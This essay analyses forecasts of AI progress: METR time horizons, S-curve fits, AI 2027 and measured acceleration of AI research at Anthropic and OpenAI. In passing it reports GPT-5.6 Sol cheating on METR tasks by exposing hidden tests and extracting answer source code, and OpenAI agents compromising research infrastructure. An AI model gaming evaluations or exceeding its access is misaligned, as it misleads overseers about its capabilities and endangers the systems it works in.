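In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that growth in METR's time horizons is slowing rather than accelerating. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had said any such point would lie far in the future.

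The fit implies a maximum time horizon of only a little over three hours, because a curve of this kind is at half its maximum at the inflection point, and METR's longest horizons around June 2025 were roughly 100 minutes. Ge and colleagues built a second model that multiplies two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. It puts the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. On this account, growth looks steadily exponential only because one technology takes off as another levels off, and that pattern will end unless researchers find another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

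The simple S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to minimise this error, measured on the horizons themselves, whereas METR's line minimises the error in the horizons' logarithms. The longest horizons dominate the raw measure, so missing a 170-minute horizon by a tenth counts for far more than missing a four-minute horizon altogether. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They consider both levelling off and continued exponential growth plausible.

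New models soon exceeded the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5, released within days of the last model in the paper's data, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite, though with a very wide confidence interval. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached twelve hours on the enlarged suite. The two-part model did little better, because it stays close to METR's original exponential until July 2026. Even starting from o3's 110 minutes, that exponential gives only about five hours for February 2026. A later version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, has a firmer title and still puts the inflection point in the past.

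Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses this failure to argue that the eventual end of every exponential trend is no reason to expect one to end just when someone analyses it. Without a model of what drives a trend, the essay recommends assuming that it will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If the present trend in AI began in 2019, that means about seven more years, with a 22% chance of a change within two years.

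This default also counts against predictions of an upward bend, since they predict that the trend will change shape. Its result depends heavily on the starting date. The essay counts from the last change of shape, which Epoch's evidence puts in 2024. By the same formula, a trend two and a half years old has a 44% chance of changing within the next two years, though the formula doesn't predict the direction of the change.

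### Where the tasks run out

Data on longer horizons could more easily distinguish superexponential from exponential growth. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, the horizon grows from one hour to eight hours in 10% less time than it would with a constant doubling time, and from one hour to one month in 27% less. The best evidence would therefore come from models with horizons of weeks, which METR's suite can't measure because it has no task longer than 30 hours. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five by January 2026 and estimated the times for the rest.

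With so few long tasks, results on easy tasks can change the longest horizon estimates. METR demonstrated this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. The original fitted curve was shallow partly because the model occasionally failed easy tasks, and a shallow curve extends to longer task lengths when there are no long tasks to constrain it.

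Other reasonable choices also lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon:

| Choice | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours |
| Tasks capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Allowance for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the same allowance | 5.3 hours |

The allowance for errors matters because the longest task-time estimates are likely to be too high. METR's analyst is very unsure how large the correction should be, and says it could be anywhere from zero to 60%. In the analysis, it made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. Applying it would therefore mainly lower the end of the series, which would remove some of any upward bend. The gap between 12 hours and 5.3 hours is more than one doubling, so the last few points are weak evidence that the trend has become superexponential.

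METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a warning that it considers measurements above that level unreliable. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with its standard setup. In some runs the model packed code into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another task it extracted the source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR scores such runs, as METR (2026) reported:

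| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That is more than four and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the pace since 2024, when horizons have doubled about every 89 days. Forecasters could draw very different conclusions from this range. If the figure is 11.3 hours, horizons had not grown since Opus 4.6 in February. At the 89-day pace, they should have reached about 35 hours by late June, which falls between the first two estimates. If the figure is 270 hours, each doubling since February would have taken about a month, and growth would look strongly superexponential.

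METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It believes that GPT-5.6 Sol is not far beyond other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to judge one model, but the result can't be used to test the trend because it already relies on it.

Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 paper still treats the May measurement of Claude Mythos as the last in METR's series, so the series ends just where the competing forecasts begin to differ. In METR's January note on the method's limitations, one of the original paper's main authors warned that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements, and the problem has grown with every model since.

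### AI 2027's curve and later models

AI 2027 used 80% horizons, which are shorter and so stayed within the suite's range for longer. Its time-horizon model starts at 15 minutes in April 2025, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released ten months later, in February 2026, has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes under METR's corrected method. The next table compares that figure with the horizon calculated from AI 2027's formula, excluding the research speed-up.

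| Shape of growth | 80% horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 70 minutes |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 78 minutes |
| Each doubling 15% shorter (the intended website curve) | 85 minutes |

The exponential curve matches the measurement, but this is weak evidence that growth is exponential. Other reasonable ways of fitting METR's data raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, and using only the private tasks lowers Opus 4.6's to about 50 minutes. The predictions of all three curves fall well inside that range. Even the choice of starting date affects the predictions more than the shape of the curve does. Starting two months earlier, at the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, gives 95, 115 and 132 minutes, all above the measurement.

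The AI Futures Project also graded the scenario as a whole, judging that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It later raised the figure to "more like 75%". At 65% of the scenario's pace from April 2025 onward, the superhuman coder would arrive in about March 2028 instead of March 2027, and at 75%, around November 2027. The forecast was about a third too fast over its first year, which is still fairly successful given how many people expected far less progress.

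The grade measures the speed of progress, while the superexponential assumption concerns how that speed changes. If growth stayed exponential, a scenario with ever shorter doublings would pull further ahead each year, so later grades should be lower. The only revision so far raised the grade by ten percentage points. That slightly favours continued acceleration, but the change is well within the uncertainty of a judgement that the scenario's authors made about their own work. The difference between the curves would also still be small. By April 2027, two years after the start, the exponential curve would be at about ten hours and the 10% curve at about 38 hours, a gap that METR could detect if it had enough long tasks by then.

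## Measured acceleration of AI research in 2026

Forecasts built on research feedback depend on AI already speeding up AI research, and speeding it up more as models improve. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research AI does, and METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. These figures concern three quantities: the share of the work that AI does, the research speed-up, and the rate at which new models become more capable. AI can do a large share of the work while the speed-up and the gain in capability are small.

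### From a share of the work to a rate of progress

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, connects the share to the speed-up. If AI takes over a share p of the work people used to do, and gets through that part s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code and the rest planning experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them. AI now writes 80% of the code, which used to take 32% of the week. Even if that code appeared instantly and needed no checking, the other 68% of the work would take as long as before, so the researcher would work 1/0.68, or 1.47, times as fast. If checking the code takes a quarter of the time that writing it took, the speed-up falls to 1.32. In Lifland's models, about half of AI progress comes from software and the rest from computing power, so capabilities would improve only about 1.16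 times as fast.

Human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

A steady rise in AI's share of the work could produce accelerating progress, as with the labour gain in Kwa's model. If AI's part takes no human time, going from 80% to 90% of the work adds more speed than all the earlier automation combined. But this requires AI to take over even the work that is hardest to automate.

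Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they change the mix when coding gets faster. Anthropic's researchers now produce eight times as much code as before. Kwa describes two ways this could have happened. In one, AI has made coding at least 23 times faster, but extra code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers have moved most of their time to other bottlenecks. In the other, AI has sped up coding much less, but extra code is valuable, so researchers keep producing more of it. Eight times the code does not mean eight times the research in either case. Nor does AI's 80% share of the code mean that AI has replaced code people used to write. If AI wrote exactly 80% of eight times as much code, people would still be writing 1.6 times as much as before, and all of AI's code would be additional.

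### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that by August Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) describes the work Claude led as done under only high-level human supervision. For the 26% figure, Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of each piece of work Claude had done, as it acknowledged in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development.

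Extrapolating from the 26% figure gives very early dates for automated AI research. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research close to fully automated by the end of that year. Kwa's S-curve method gives a similar answer. The share rose from 1% to 26% in six months, a gain of 3.5 logits, and at that pace it would reach 99% around June 2027, five years before Kwa's own forecast.

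Extrapolating this trend is a poor way to predict when research will be automated. The trend covers six months, and leading a task under supervision is different from finishing it alone. On the same Anthropic chart, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously. If leading 26% of the work saved 26% of the labour, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast.

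OpenAI published a different set of measurements in September. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, whereas before June the agents had worked less in total than the humans. The median researcher, ranked by use, went from modest use of coding agents in January to more than $600 worth a day at OpenAI's public prices. These figures measure activity, and as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents but does not measure how many researchers the agents could replace.

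OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such metrics, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot. High-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what the agents write. Some of the better evidence is that fewer researchers now ask colleagues for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and that one team has stopped holding support sessions because so few people came.

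### A fifteen-minute horizon on real research

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Agents finished 86% of tasks under fifteen minutes without human intervention. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam used these results to calculate an 80% time horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. It was about fifteen minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July's results were similar to those for the whole period.

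Naam compares this with Epoch's benchmark index, which implies an 80% horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, sixteen times as long. Some gap is unsurprising because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, but a sixteenfold gap amounts to four doublings. If a forecaster uses benchmark horizons to predict when AI will do real research unaided, four extra doublings would delay the predicted date by about a year on an exponential curve with the 89-day doubling time.

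The flat trend is harder to interpret than the gap. OpenAI reports that researchers now delegate longer and higher-level work, so the tasks in each length group may have become harder as people trusted the agents more. If so, agents could improve a great deal while their success rate stayed the same. OpenAI also found that success rates generally rose between January and July in several of the groups. Naam counts only successes that needed no intervention, so this rise is compatible with Naam's reading if people still stepped in about as often. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the latest six months needed at least one intervention.

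The short unaided horizon in Naam's figures is also a much weaker reason to doubt that AI is speeding up research now than to doubt that the Automated Coder is close. An agent that does six hours of work and needs one correction has still saved most of a day, but it couldn't replace the person who made the correction, which the Automated Coder has to do.

### METR's findings inside Anthropic

The best evidence on the rate of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen staff and saw data on training, computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

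METR relied partly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index, and compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth. The result is higher than Anthropic's published estimates and depends on which models and benchmarks are included.

| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | at least 1.5 times |
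| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4 times |

The last two rows come from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The drop to 1.4 fits that warning, since even an ordinary pace would look like acceleration compared with a slow period. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it consists of tasks whose results are easy to check.

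The choice of starting point can matter even more. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* fitted two straight lines to the Epoch scores of Anthropic's models up to Claude Mythos Preview. With the break between the lines at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times the earlier rate. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rose to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times the earlier rate, but only two months of data follow that break. METR's estimate covers a full year and includes several models trained since, so one exceptional model affects it less.

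METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but that other causes played a large part in late 2025. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Suppose the old pace was 1, with software and computing power each contributing 0.5. The new pace is 2, and computing power still contributes 0.5, so software contributes 1.5. Without AI's 80% of the increase, the total would be 1.2 and software would contribute 0.7. AI would then be making software research about 2.1 times (1.5/0.7) as fast as it would be with only whatever help AI gave before October 2025. This estimate depends on METR's uncertain figures and on the assumption that software and computing power contributed equally to the old pace.

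Staff give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls in October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They had reported half that a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

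A twelvefold gain for individuals would still be consistent with a doubling for the company. In Kwa's model, research output rises with labour to the power of about 0.2, so twelve times the labour makes research only about 1.6 times as fast.

### What Anthropic had told the public

Anthropic's earlier public statements were more cautious. Its August risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In a September system card, Anthropic still reported no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI.

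Much of this disagreement is about whether an uncertain estimate falls above or below a round number, which matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to that number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

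Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

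METR's assessment is good evidence that one company sped up, and fair evidence that AI was the main reason by October. It is weaker evidence for superexponential growth, because it may again show only a single change of slope. The estimates rose within weeks from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9, partly because each could draw on newer models. This rise is consistent with continuing acceleration, but the intervals are much wider than the differences between the estimates. METR's view that AI's contribution has grown since late 2025 is also consistent with continuing acceleration.

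### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Leaders of both companies think AI research is accelerating enough to be dangerous. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Pachocki also signed a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and others warning that automated research could compress years of progress into months. The paper notes that limited hardware, diminishing returns or incomplete automation could prevent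 this.

Both men see internal data that outsiders don't. But a twofold or even tenfold speed-up in research doesn't by itself show that progress will keep accelerating. Whether it does depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the next one.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work this out with a model of two feedback loops. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, the software efficiency S of the earlier equations. Better algorithms affect the discovery of further ones directly, usually by leaving harder problems behind. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements. An elasticity measures the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself, with human labour and computing power held fixed, if

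(effect of A on new improvements) + (effect of A on capability) × (effect of capability on new improvements) > 1,

where each effect is an elasticity. In the notation used earlier, the first term is 1 − β and the product is m, so the condition is again m > β.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch's index. They calculate that the loop requires each additional point on the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They therefore conclude that the loop is "not currently strong enough", although they see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising. Dividing 9 by 15 gives the equivalent of an r of about 0.6. If r stayed constant and inputs stopped growing, each doubling of research productivity would take about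 1.6 times as long as the last.

The 9% figure may well be too high. Epoch's index rises by about 15 points a year, and a 9% gain for each point would make research 3.6 times as productive every year. METR's figures imply a smaller gain per point. At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic gained roughly 29 points in the year to October, and by the rough estimate above, its research sped up by a factor of 2.1 over that year. That is less than 3% a point, so the loop would have to be more than five times as strong to sustain itself. Naam estimated separately, before METR's assessment appeared, that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong. The agreement is weak evidence, because company-wide figures and engineers' reports measure productivity differently and METR's 80% is a guess.

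The feedback loop is weak today but could strengthen quickly. By Amdahl's law, each further piece of work that AI takes over adds more to the speed-up than the last, so the gain per index point should rise as automation spreads, until the tasks left to people or the supply of chips limit it. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion and said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

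noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, sets out the wider disagreement. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answers that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from useless to extraordinary in a few years by applying enormous persistence to problems within reach. The comparison works best for research that a quick experiment can check. It works less well for choosing which large training run to pay for.

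Forecasters have mostly predicted faster progress since METR's assessment. The AI Futures Project published a new timelines update in response. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi disagrees with that update, putting the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

### Training pauses and unreleased models

The pauses of 2026 make all these trends harder to interpret. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. Reinforcement learning fell sharply, and the company paused it for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power used for reinforcement learning on its Astra models went to testing safety and security measures.

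Slower releases after such a pause would look like diminishing returns on a graph of capability against date, even if AI were helping researchers as much as before. A burst of releases when training resumed could look like acceleration. Naam's horizon figures are mostly unaffected, because they end in July and cover only eleven days after the shutdown.

The pause also reduced research less than it seemed to. OpenAI restricted Astra further on 7 August, and within a week Astra-class models' share of computing power in the reinforcement learning workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Researchers therefore kept working, but on weaker models, and some of what they learned may speed up work on later models.

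The public record omits unreleased models, which biases it in the other direction. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not yet released when METR studied them, and the acceleration is much clearer when those models are included. thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and that its pace did not otherwise change. A company that delays releases for safety reasons will look slower from outside than it is, and public indices will show an acceleration only after it has happened.
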